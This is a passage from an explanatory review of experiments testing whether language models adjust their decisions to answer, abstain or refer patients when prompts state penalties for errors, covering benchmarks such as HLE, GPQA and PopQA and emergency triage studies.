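The model's utility of −0.688 on HLE is equivalent to losing about 7.6 points per question at a penalty of 10, or about 69 points at a penalty of 100. Fewer than a third of its answers could have been right. Its regret was 0.368 and 81% of its decisions broke the rule, which means that in those cases its stated confidence was on average 46 percentage points from the threshold. It typically answered at about 50% confidence when it needed more than 90%.

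Applying the threshold removes nearly all of this loss, but mainly because the model then declines nearly every question. The result is still slightly worse than never answering. All ten models do worse than never answering on HLE at these penalties, even after the threshold is applied, and their utilities range from −0.004 to −0.462. Their stated confidence was good enough to show that they should answer much less often, but not to identify a set of questions worth answering.

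GPQA provides clearer evidence that GPT-5-nano failed to use its confidence when deciding whether to answer. It answered almost every question and got about two thirds right, close to its average stated confidence of 68%. The prompt gave the penalty, but the model still answered when it needed to be at least 91% sure. Three other models, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2, also had a calibration error below 0.1 on GPQA at high penalties. All four lost points because of their decisions about when to answer, and would have at least broken even if the threshold had been applied.

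On GSM8K, GPT-5-nano's decisions about whether to answer almost never matched its stated confidence, but it scored higher than it would have by following the threshold. It was right well over 90% of the time while reporting an average confidence of 81%, so applying the threshold would have discarded many correct answers. Its result on RiskEval's measure of consistency was nearly as poor as on GPQA, even though continuing to answer was the right choice on GSM8K.

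### When overconfidence looks like consistency

The opposite problem appears among the other models. These are results for five of the ten on HLE, again at penalties of 10 and above:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions matching the threshold | Utility from its own decisions | Utility with the threshold applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
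| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 94% | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest policy consistency of the ten models but the worst result with the threshold applied. Its stated confidence was badly inflated and often high enough to justify answering, so its answers counted as consistent even though many of them were wrong.

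On HLE, calibration error at high penalties ranged from 0.47 to 0.85, so the models' stated confidence was very inaccurate. Their losses there come from poor estimates as well as poor decisions, which weakens the paper's claim that models can estimate their uncertainty but fail to act on it. The claim holds much better on GPQA, at least for the four models with low calibration error.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may differ from the estimate that guides its decisions. GPT-5-nano's results on GSM8K fit that possibility. But such a difference would not excuse the results on HLE. Either the models' real confidence was low and they ignored the penalty, or it was above 99% on nearly every question and they were even more overconfident than their stated confidence suggested.

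### A second sweep of penalties

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, ran a similar test on 11 frontier models, using questions from GSM8K, GPQA and the medical exam set MedQA. They told the models the penalty for a wrong answer, allowed them to abstain and asked them to maximise their expected score. The penalties were 1, 5, 25 and 100, and a control condition had no penalty.

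The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. Neither rate changed much between a penalty of 1 and a penalty of 100. A model that answered everything and got 10% wrong would average 0.8 points per question at a penalty of 1 and 0.4 at a penalty of 5, but would lose 1.6 at a penalty of 25 and 9.1 at a penalty of 100.

A model can be right to abstain at the same rate under different penalties. On an easy benchmark such as GSM8K, a model that is 95% sure of most answers should give them at penalties of both 1 and 5, because answering requires only 50% and 83% confidence. The failure is clear at penalties of 25 and 100, where the required confidence rises to 96% and 99% but errors continue at about the same rate.

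Models trained to reason at length did no better. Mohamadi and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-Reasoner could be among the least responsive to the penalty. In some cases, accuracy fell as the penalty rose.

### Why the tests disagree

In all three tests, models answered far too often when the penalty for a wrong answer was high. The results differed on whether the penalty had any effect. Kalai and colleagues found that models abstained more as the threshold rose, while the other two teams found almost no change.

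Several differences could explain this. Kalai and colleagues used short factual questions, which a model either remembers or doesn't, while the other tests relied mostly on problems that a model can work through to some answer. Kalai and colleagues also tested four models that were their companies' leading ones, while many of the models in RiskEval were not. But Mohamadi and colleagues tested frontier models too and found almost no response, so size alone doesn't explain the difference well.

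The prompt's wording may also matter. A prompt that offers 75% credit for abstaining nearly states the confidence threshold, whereas a model given "−3 for an incorrect answer" has to calculate it. GPT-4o and the other models that Kumaran and colleagues tested also abstained more when the prompt stated the required confidence directly. However, a small check by Kalai and colleagues suggested that performance is similar with either wording.

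### Exam questions and exam behaviour

The models may also have answered because the tests looked like exams. HLE, GPQA and GSM8K normally give no credit for a blank, and RiskEval's prompt describes the model as a test-taker. A model that has learned to guess on such questions might keep guessing even when the prompt includes a different scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues go further and suggest that the usual benchmarks leave language models always in exam mode.

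Their own results suggest that this claim is too strong. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring, and Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third. When the prompt said that only correct answers counted, Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so it had been withholding some answers it could get right. Both models evidently behave differently when someone simply asks a question than they would in an exam.

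RiskEval also tested GPT-5-mini. On HLE, with stated penalties of 10 and above, only 26% of its decisions to answer or abstain matched the threshold. Nearly any abstention would match at such high thresholds, so the model is unlikely to have declined much more than a quarter of the questions. It therefore declined trivia questions with no stated penalty far more often than expert questions with a severe one.

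This is what we would expect if exam-like prompts encourage guessing, but the comparison isn't fair because the questions also differ. Models may find it easier to detect when they can't answer a trivia question. A fair test would give GPT-5-mini the same HLE questions with the same penalty, once as an exam and once as a request from someone who needs the answer.

### Points as costs

Losing 100 points has no consequences for a language model, so the penalty can affect its decision only if it treats a high score as the aim of the task. RiskEval's prompt includes the scoring rule but no instruction to get the highest score. It also includes the phrase "provide your best answer", which a model could easily interpret as an instruction to answer rather than decline.

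That wording can't be the whole explanation, because Mohamadi and colleagues asked for the highest expected score and abstention still stayed close to zero. People can also adjust without large rewards. The volunteers in the dots experiment were also playing for points, and they moved their criterion about a third of the way to its best position.

But a model that ignores point penalties might still have learned from human writing to be careful about doses. "A wrong answer loses 99 points" and "a nurse is about to inject this" could call for the same confidence threshold for answering, yet affect the model's behavior very differently. These experiments test only the first kind of prompt, so they don't show that a model would be equally careless when a nurse is about to act on its answer.

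These tests show that an engineer can't make these models safe for the nurse just by adding a large penalty to the prompt. This holds whether the model misjudged its confidence, failed to calculate the threshold or disregarded the points.

### Newer models and current benchmarks

The models in these experiments date from 2025, and their successors are much more capable. Greater accuracy raises the score at any penalty, so a newer model could beat the always-abstain baseline on SimpleQA at a penalty of 3 without responding to the penalty. Gemini 3 Pro was already close to beating it. To test whether later models respond to the stakes, experimenters need to measure how abstention changes with the penalty, using questions that the models still often get wrong.

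Overconfidence, at least, has outlasted the models in these tests, as the earlier results for GPT-5.6 Sol show.

Some benchmarks and developers now report more than accuracy. HLE publishes a calibration error alongside each model's accuracy, but Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't measure made-up answers. A model that always reports 0% confidence has a perfect calibration error if all its answers are wrong, and the worst possible one if they are all right.

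Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's testing, uses a "net score" that adds 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. This can change which model looks best. In the SimpleQA runs without a stated rule, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy of the four models but the second-highest net score. Kalai and colleagues did not design those runs to compare models, however.

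The net score discourages wild guessing, but it applies the same 50% threshold to every question. A developer could raise a model's score by training it to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, whoever is asking. The pub quiz team would then get fewer answers than it should, and the nurse would still get a figure with an 80% chance of being right.

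## Why a stated penalty often fails to move the decision

Researchers have tested three explanations for why a penalty in the prompt changes so little. A model may be able to answer questions, judge its confidence and decide whether a bet is worth taking, but fail to do all three in one reply. It may respond to the wording of the option to abstain but hardly at all to the size of the penalty. Or training may have given it a habit of answering that persists even when the prompt states a penalty. Another, simpler possibility is that small models have no usable confidence estimate to compare with a threshold.

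### Combining skills that work separately

Wu and colleagues tested whether models can combine these skills. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a smaller version of each, all of which newer models have since replaced. The four-option questions came from MedQA, GPQA and MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The researchers told the models how many points each outcome earned, with 0 for refusing, and asked them to score as high as possible. Under the strictest scoring, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, for a threshold of 89%. Under the most lenient, a right answer earned 8 and a wrong one lost 1, for a threshold of 11%. A model should never refuse under the most lenient scoring, because even a blind guess is right 25% of the time.

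Stating the payoffs barely helped. Under the harshest payoffs, the average score on GPQA rose from −3.66 to −3.47 points per question, while refusing every question would have scored 0. Under the mildest, models still refused some questions and scored slightly worse than they did when the prompt didn't mention points.

The models failed most clearly when a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, which made refusing the best choice however sure the model was. They refused only 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions. Wu and colleagues then replaced the questions with a choice between picking one of four boxes and declining, with the same payoffs, in 100 different wordings. The models declined 93% to 99% of the time, so they could evidently identify the bet as a bad one when there was no question to answer.

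Wu and colleagues conclude that models can reason about expected value but can't combine it with answering and judging confidence. To test this, they split the task into three separate calls. The model answered the question in one call and estimated the chance that the answer was right in the next. The last call supplied that estimate and the payoffs and asked for a decision. For comparison, another prompt listed the same three steps but asked for all of them in a single reply. These are the average scores of the six models:

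| Prompt | GPQA (1 / −8) | MedQA (1 / −8) | MMLU (1 / −8) | GPQA (8 / −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs not mentioned | −3.66 | −0.62 | −0.41 | 0.41 |
| Payoffs stated | −3.47 | −0.57 | −0.36 | 0.40 |
| Three steps in one reply | −3.43 | −0.60 | −0.39 | 0.39 |
| Three separate calls | −1.31 | −0.16 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

(The last column gives scores as a share of the maximum.)

Listing the steps did almost nothing, while running them as separate calls removed most of the losses. Only part of this improvement came from the models refusing far more often. GPT-4o's score on MedQA rose from 0.16 to 0.48, which it could only reach by giving many correct answers and withholding many wrong ones. On GPQA, every model still scored below the always-abstain baseline, even with separate calls.

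The separate calls also made models much more likely to do the arithmetic. Suppose a model is 95% sure and the payoffs are 1 and −8. Answering earns an average of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points, which is better than 0, so the model should answer. Wu and colleagues print one reply in which the model does this calculation, and another in which it starts from the same confidence and payoffs but skips the calculation and concludes that the possible loss outweighs the possible gain. The second model was too cautious, because answering is worthwhile at these payoffs when confidence is above 89%. Without the calculation, a model relies on a rough impression that 8 is a large number, which can make it too cautious or not cautious enough.

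Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also needed the separate calls. At the harshest payoffs, these calls raised o3-mini's GPQA score from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.41 to −0.23.

Separate calls also helped by hiding the reasoning behind an answer from the call that estimated confidence in it, so the gain doesn't measure only how well models weigh a bet. In the main experiments, that call saw only the letter of the chosen answer. When Wu and colleagues included the reasoning, the models became more overconfident, and the final score was lower in 10 of 12 comparisons.

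The explanation also fits poorly with the extreme payoff. When a right answer earns nothing, the model can decide from the payoffs alone, without estimating its confidence or even reading the question. A model that answers anyway is responding to the question and overlooking the payoffs, which looks more like a habit of answering than trouble combining three skills.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) later retested part of this result in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, giving 20 models choices between gambles. Reasoning models chose much as a payoff-maximising agent would, regardless of how the options were ordered or framed. Conversational models were considerably less rational, and comparisons between paired open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains much of the difference. Reasoning models therefore probably no longer struggle to weigh a gamble presented on its own. Yet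 Mohamadi and colleagues found them among the least responsive to a stated penalty, so a model that can weigh a gamble may not do so when it has a question to answer.

### How the prompt offers abstention

In a November 2026 study, Moon separated the effect of the wording from the effect of the threshold. The study tested open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from four families (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3) on short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. From each family, Moon took three checkpoints, versions saved at successive stages of training. The first came after training on example replies, the second came after training on which of two replies people or models preferred, and the third was the released model.

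The basic prompt used the rule from Kalai and colleagues, under which the model should abstain below a given probability and receives a stated credit for abstaining. Moon then added one line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." At a threshold of 75%, that line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it reduced it by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

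Other wordings also had large effects, though all but one in this table state the same threshold:

| Prompt (threshold 75% unless noted) | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| Basic rule with a request for a brief reply | 9% |
| Plain instruction to answer only if more than 75% sure | 10% |
| Basic rule | 20% |
| Rule stated as a penalty of 3 points | 24% |
| Rule stated as points, naming "I don't know" as the reply | 35% |
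| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |
| Basic rule with the "I abstain" line | 91% |

The "I abstain" line both names a way to abstain and rules out longer replies. Asking for brevity alone lowered abstention, so the named reply probably matters more. Just giving permission to say "I don't know", without any number, also produced more abstention than any of the rules did without the "I abstain" line.

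At a threshold of 50%, the line had already pushed abstention to 93%, which left little room for a further rise. But abstention also barely rose in some models that had plenty of room. Moon tested eight other models with up to 32 billion parameters, and four of them abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line in place. Their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found equally large effects of wording in other models. When prompts included the same sentence merely allowing "I don't know", the share of PopQA questions answered fell from 97% to 29% for GPT-5 mini, from 99.9% to 70% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and from 96% to 0.2% for a small Llama model.

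### Rewarding abstention and penalising errors

Zong and colleagues also varied the points. Every prompt in this part allowed the model to say it didn't know and asked for its confidence, but only some offered points for abstaining. The table shows how many of PopQA's 14,267 questions GPT-5 mini answered. The thresholds are calculated from the points, with abstention counted as 0 where the prompt offered nothing for it.

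| Points for right / wrong / abstaining | Threshold | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / not mentioned | 0% | 88% |
| 1 / −1 / not mentioned | 50% | 85% |
| 1 / 0 / 0.2 | 20% | 77% |
| 1 / 0 / 0.8 | 80% | 74% |
| 1 / −1 / 0.2 | 60% | 69% |
| 1 / −1 / 0.8 | 90% | 65% |
| 1 / −100 / 0.4 | 99.4% | 69% |

A penalty of 1 point with no reward for abstaining raises the threshold for answering from 0% to 50%, and coverage fell by 3 percentage points. Adding a reward of 0.2 raises the threshold only from 50% to 60%, but coverage fell by 16 percentage points. Once the prompt mentioned a reward, its size hardly mattered, as raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 lowered coverage by only about 4 percentage points. The model also answered less at a threshold of 20% with a reward than at 50% without one, although it should answer more when the threshold is lower.

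In the last row, which is the relevant one for the nurse, the reward was 0.4 and coverage stayed at about 69% when the penalty rose from 1 to 100.

In another extreme case, abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer only 1, so the model should never have answered, even when it knew the answer. It still gave about two thirds of the correct answers it knew, which closely resembles the failure Wu and colleagues found with older models. Multiplying all the points by up to 1,000 also made little difference, but this is correct because the threshold for answering stays the same.

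A limitation of these results is that Zong and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini with its reasoning set to the minimum, so it had little chance to calculate before replying.

A list of principles affected the model's decisions more than most changes to the point values did. Zong and colleagues told the model, among other things, to be truthful and humble and to assume nothing without evidence. With 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, this lowered the share of questions it answered from 69% to 56%. The extra abstentions were fairly well chosen, since the model withheld 64% of the answers it would have got wrong, up from 48%, while still giving 81% of those it would have got right, down from 90%.

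Better wording made the model more selective, but not selective enough to meet the threshold in the prompt. Under this scoring, answering is better than declining only when the answer is more than 70% likely to be right, and only about 65% of the model's answers were right. It averaged 0.34 points per question and would have averaged 0.40 by never answering.

### When the wording carries information

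Wording can reasonably affect a model's decision when it tells the model something useful. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice mathematics questions, so that abstaining was always best. They counted how often models chose one of the remaining options on questions they had reliably solved in the original version. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2 points changed this rate by at most 1.5 percentage points in each of the six models. Telling the models that there might be no valid option lowered it by 8 to 30 percentage points, compared with a prompt that only stated the scoring. Gemini 3 Flash's rate, for example, fell from 31% to 9%.

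This is weaker evidence against the penalty than it seems. A model that notices the missing answer should abstain at any penalty, so changing the penalty should not change its behaviour. The instruction also gave the models a reason to look for a missing answer, which the penalty did not.

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), Ling, Liu and colleagues gave three models logic problems to mark true or false, then added "Unknown" as a third choice. The models chose it for 34.5% of the problems, and average accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect. One model wrote that it would use the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary multiple-choice questions changed little.

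Ling and colleagues argue that much of this abstention imitates the surface pattern of doubt, because the models got about 66% of the abandoned problems right when they had to choose. But guessing would get 50%, and someone who is 66% sure should decline whenever an error loses more than about 2 points. Many of these abstentions would therefore have been correct for the programmer, who faces a penalty of 3. "Unknown" can also be a correct answer in logic when the premises don't settle the matter. The models nearly always explained their choice that way, so they may have misjudged the logic instead of doubting themselves. The "Cerulean" result still shows that a spare option encourages models to abstain even when no penalty is mentioned.

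*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that an explicit option to abstain increased abstention on medical questions far more than altering the questions did.

### Checking the same question at several thresholds

An average abstention rate can hide what happens on individual questions. If a model switches from answering to abstaining on slightly more questions than it switches the other way, the average looks like a weak but sensible response. Moon therefore asked each question at five thresholds: 50%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 99%.

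If a model with a fixed confidence declines a question at one threshold, it should also decline it at every higher threshold. Only six of the 32 possible sequences of five decisions fit this pattern.

With the basic rule, an average of 13.5% of questions broke the pattern, ranging from 1.4% for one OLMo 2 checkpoint to 40.1% for the released OLMo 3. OLMo 2 answered almost everything at every threshold and so had few chances to contradict itself, which means its low figures are not evidence that it followed the rule. Adding the "I abstain" line brought the average down to 2% because the models then declined almost everything.

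Unstable decisions may account for many of the reversals. In a separate test, Moon sampled OLMo 3's decision five times for each of 100 questions at a single threshold, and the five decisions matched on only 45 questions. A small change in the prompt could easily reverse such a close decision. Moon also can't rule out that a higher threshold lowers a model's confidence in its answer. Either way, an engineer who raised the threshold for the nurse would sometimes cause OLMo 3 to give her a figure it had withheld from the programmer.

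### Supplying the probability

A model might ignore the threshold because it doesn't know how likely it is to be right. To test this, Moon showed the model a question and its own earlier answer, stated the probability that this answer was correct, and gave the usual rule. The model then only had to compare two numbers in the prompt to decide whether to give the answer or abstain.

Moon varied the stated probability from 20% to 95% and the threshold from 50% to 90%. At probabilities of 60%, 70%, 80% and 85%, a model that follows the rule gives the answer when the threshold is 50% and withholds it when the threshold is 90%. Moon measured how far the chance of giving the answer fell between those two thresholds, then subtracted the change at 20%, 40% and 95%, where the right decision is the same at both. Perfect compliance scores 1, and ignoring the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged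 0.037.

The released OLMo 3 had the highest score of the 12, at 0.093. As the stated threshold rose from 50% to 90%, its switching point, the probability at which it was equally likely to give or withhold an answer, rose only from 55% to 68%. It also switched very gradually from withholding answers to giving them as their stated probability increased. For an answer with a stated probability of 80%, the fitted curves imply a 76% chance of giving it at the 50% threshold and a 64% chance at the 90% threshold, when the chances should have been 100% and 0%. In Tulu 3, the switching point fell when it should have risen.

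Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave about as much weight to their own estimate, measured by the probability they assigned to the answer being true, as to the supplied number. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the supplied number, so its result is the clearest evidence of a failure to apply the threshold.

Moon then removed the question and answer, leaving only a stated probability, a threshold and the choice. The average score rose from 0.037 to 0.182, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints rose from 0.03–0.05 to 0.30–0.51. Wu and colleagues had reported the same contrast between a bare bet and a bet attached to a question, but Moon found it in different models and with the confidence already supplied. Moon's result supports their observation but weakens their explanation, because the models no longer had to answer or estimate anything. Seeing a concrete answer was enough to make them disregard the rule. Moon used only one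 prompt for each combination in this version, so these increases are rough estimates.

### Whether training made answering the default

If most training rewards correct answers and gives nothing for abstaining, models should learn to answer regardless of the scoring rules in the prompt. Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for this using questions that have no proper answer. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from. The extra training in reasoning lowered abstention on these questions by an average of 24%, even in mathematics and science, where such training concentrates. Letting the models reason for longer generally improved accuracy but worsened abstention further. Sometimes a model expressed doubt in its written reasoning but not in its final answer.

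Kirichenko and colleagues also tracked Tulu 3 through its training. Overall, post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, made the model better at recognising unanswerable questions, except those with missing context. But the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, made it worse. That fits the theory, since under such a reward a guess scores at least as well as an admission of ignorance. But these questions test whether a model notices a defect, and the penalty for a wrong answer did not vary, so the drop might reflect poorer attention to the question rather than greater willingness to guess.

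Other results show that ordinary training can also make models more reluctant to answer. Ling and colleagues compared Gemma 4 models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning made the smaller models much more inclined to answer "Unknown", but had little of this effect on the largest ones. In Moon's tests at a threshold of 75%, OLMo 3 abstained on 48% of questions after training on example replies and on 70% after preference training. With the same prompt and questions, Tulu 3 stayed at 5% or 6% throughout.

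So training seems to leave each model with its own level of caution, and not always with a habit of answering. The form of the prompt can shift that level a great deal, while the size of the penalty seems to shift it very little. GPT-5-mini, which declined most SimpleQA questions without being told to, also fits this description better than it fits a simple tendency to guess.

Preference training consistently made Moon's models more overconfident. On multiple-choice questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy widened by 9.3 percentage points, with increases in all four families, while accuracy hardly changed. Confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. Moon found that dividing the models' raw scores by a single constant, which makes all the probabilities less extreme, removed nearly all of the added overconfidence. Despite the added overconfidence,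 the models' scores on short factual questions under the stated rule improved with preference training in every family, though all stayed below the always-abstain baseline.

### Whether small models have usable confidence

Small models may fail because they can't distinguish the questions they can answer correctly from those they can't. When forced to answer, Moon's checkpoints got between 35% and 61% of the questions right, yet most of the checkpoints stated a confidence of at least 90% for nearly every answer. A model that acted on those figures would almost never abstain at a threshold of 75%.

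The models' decisions only weakly matched their stated confidence. They answered just 6 percentage points more often when it was above the threshold than when it was below. The probability they assigned to their own answer being true was more informative, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.83, so the models had usable information even if they didn't state it. It is unclear whether they used it when deciding to abstain, because Moon's comparisons changed with the grading method and with how the analysis treated answers that differed between prompts.

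Poor confidence estimates can't explain why models choose badly when a right answer earns nothing, or when abstaining earns 40 times as much as being right. In those cases, a model can find the best choice without judging whether it knows the answer. Knowing more doesn't make a model respond to the threshold either. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 beat the always-abstain baseline by 0.33 points per question at a threshold of 75%, but its abstention rate fell from 40% at a threshold of 50% to 37% at 90%.

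Qwen3-14B's behavior is the hardest to explain by missing skills. When Moon supplied the probability, the model scored 0.46, the best of any model, although on only 20 questions. Its own estimates also ranked right answers above wrong ones with the best AUROC, 0.88. It could therefore compare a probability with a threshold, and its own estimates were a good signal of which answers were right. But when it had to decide about its own answers, with the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention rate only from 63% to 66%.

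## Emergency triage, where stated costs do change decisions

In the experiments so far, telling models how bad a mistake would be usually changed their behavior little. Emergency triage, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, is an exception. A missed emergency can kill the patient, while an unnecessary trip to hospital wastes the patient's and the doctor's time. Several current models change their recommendations when the prompt states how bad one mistake is relative to the other.

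### The missed emergencies

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that advises people on their symptoms and how soon to see a doctor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested it within days of the launch on 60 case descriptions written by clinicians. Each description had 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and sex, giving 960 replies in total. The tool had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now.

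In 64 of these cases, the physicians on the team judged that the patient clearly needed the emergency department. ChatGPT Health told 33 of those patients (52%) to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

The 64 cases came from only four descriptions of two conditions, a severe asthma attack and ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The tool missed none of another 128 cases, which were textbook emergencies such as strokes. In one asthma case, its response described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well" but concluded that the findings didn't prove respiratory failure.

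Newer assistants still miss some emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that 8% of ChatGPT-5.5's replies to high-risk respiratory questions recommended less urgent care than the patient needed, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. Each assistant gave 50 replies.

A model that misses an emergency may have thought one unlikely, or it may have recognised the risk but required too much certainty before sending the patient to hospital. The miss rate doesn't show which happened. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reused the ChatGPT Health cases to separate these two explanations.

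### Recovering the costs from the decisions

The experiment covered six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each at three levels of reasoning. In one query, the model read a case and gave the probability that the patient needed emergency care. In a separate query, it read the same case and gave a yes-or-no decision on whether the patient should go to the emergency department. Because the queries were separate, the decision could not influence the stated probability.

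Suppose a missed emergency costs *R* times as much as an unnecessary referral, and the chance of an emergency is *p*. Keeping the patient at home then has an expected cost of *pR*, and referring them has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Referral is better when *p* is above 1/(1 + *R*). For a patient with a 12% chance of an emergency, this gives:

| *R* | Refer when *p* is above | Expected cost of not referring | Expected cost of referring | Better choice |
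|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.12 | 0.88 | Don't refer |
| 5 | 16.7% | 0.60 | 0.88 | Don't refer |
| 10 | 9.1% | 1.20 | 0.88 | Refer |

The calculation also works in reverse. If a model refers nearly everyone to whom it gives more than a 16.7% chance and nearly nobody below that, it is acting as if *R* were 5. Real decisions are less tidy, so the researchers fit a curve. The method comes from Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, who assume that a model usually picks the option with the lower expected cost but sometimes doesn't. For a choice between referring and not referring, the log-odds of referral are

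*p* × *c*(miss) − (1 − *p*) × *c*(unnecessary referral)

and the fit finds the two costs that best explain the decisions. Costs of 10 and 2 put the even point at 16.7%, so *R* is 5. Costs of 5 and 1 give the same *R*, but describe a model that switches less sharply. At a 30% chance of an emergency, it would refer 69% of patients instead of 83%.

The recovered *R* is accurate only if the model acts on the probabilities it states. If a model acts as though a patient has a 9% chance of an emergency but reports 17%, the method will find an *R* of about 5 instead of 10. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this mismatch in medical diagnosis. If a model's stated probability captures everything it knows about the patient, researchers who have that probability should not predict the true diagnosis any better when they also know the model's decision.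 The decisions did help, but only slightly for the strongest models. In the triage study, a single recovered threshold generally matched 80% to 100% of a model's decisions.

### How much of the failure was the threshold

The main analysis used 576 cases, made up of the 64 clear emergencies and 512 others. It left out 384 cases in which the physicians thought the patient needed urgent attention but weren't sure it had to be in an emergency department. The probabilities given by the four models in the main comparison (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5, all with high reasoning) ranked these patients very well, with AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99. In a larger set of 1,248 cases, which counted the uncertain ones as emergencies, their AUROCs were between 0.88 and 0.94.

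ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies in the main analysis and unnecessarily referred about 10% of the other patients. With no costs in the prompt, the other model families caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and unnecessarily referred 12% to 28% of other patients.

Which behaviour is better depends on *R*. Even a model at the worse end of both ranges would miss about 4 emergencies and make 143 unnecessary referrals, compared with 33 and 51 for ChatGPT Health. ChatGPT Health would be the better choice only if a missed emergency were less than about three times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

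Yamin and colleagues conclude that an implicit preference against referral explains much of ChatGPT Health's failure, but not all of it. The tool caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same rate of unnecessary referrals. GPT-5-mini is reportedly the model behind the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested.

The bell-curve model from signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of this unexplained part. An AUROC of 0.95, the lowest in the main comparison, corresponds to a *d′* of about 2.3. With that *d′* and a 10% rate of unnecessary referrals, the tool should have caught about 85% of the emergencies. It caught 48%, so its threshold seems to account for less than half of the shortfall on the main cases. The gap is much smaller in the larger set, where the tool caught 42% with 8% unnecessary referrals and an AUROC of 0.88 would allow about 60%.

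The effect of stating the costs supports the same conclusion. When the prompt gave an *R* of 5 or 10, GPT-5-mini with reasoning correctly referred roughly 50% more emergencies and made no more unnecessary referrals. Lowering the referral threshold normally increases both correct and unnecessary referrals, so a lower threshold alone can't explain the improvement.

The second caveat is that the researchers couldn't reproduce ChatGPT Health. The version tested in January is no longer available, and OpenAI hasn't published its system prompt, safeguards or exact configuration. Any of these could have made the tool behave differently from GPT-5-mini.

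The form of the question may also matter. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gave the same four emergency descriptions to six frontier models. The models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original answer format and 50% when they could reply freely. Every miss in the free replies was advice to see a doctor that same day, which the grading put in the 24-to-48-hour category. The yes-or-no question in the triage study has no such middle option, which could explain part of the difference between its models and ChatGPT Health.

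A preference against referral also doesn't explain ChatGPT Health's errors with healthier patients. It recommended overly urgent care in 65% of the cases that needed only monitoring at home, although it sent none of those patients to the emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the tool tends to choose the middle of the urgency scale, which would explain why it recommends too little urgency for the most serious cases and too much for the mildest.

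### What models do when nobody states the costs

The models' default decisions all implied that a missed emergency was worse than an unnecessary referral, but the ratio between the two costs varied widely, from moderate to high, and changed with the level of reasoning. A clinic that switched models or changed the reasoning setting could therefore unintentionally change how many patients it sends to hospital.

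A model's stated priorities are not a reliable guide to its decisions. In a study of diagnosis, Yamin and colleagues asked four model configurations what relative costs they would assign to a missed illness and a false alarm. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the stated costs predicted only 24% of its decisions, while costs inferred from its behaviour predicted 82%. The models generally overstated how much more weight they gave to a missed illness than to a false alarm.

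### How closely models follow a stated ratio

Yamin and colleagues then put a ratio in the triage prompt, from a missed emergency being 100 times as costly as an unnecessary referral to its being a hundredth as costly. The prompt also told the model to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. They recovered a ratio from the decisions at each setting and compared it with the one they had requested:

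| Models | Response to the requested ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning | Followed it closely across most of the range |
| GPT-5.4 with minimal reasoning | Also followed it |
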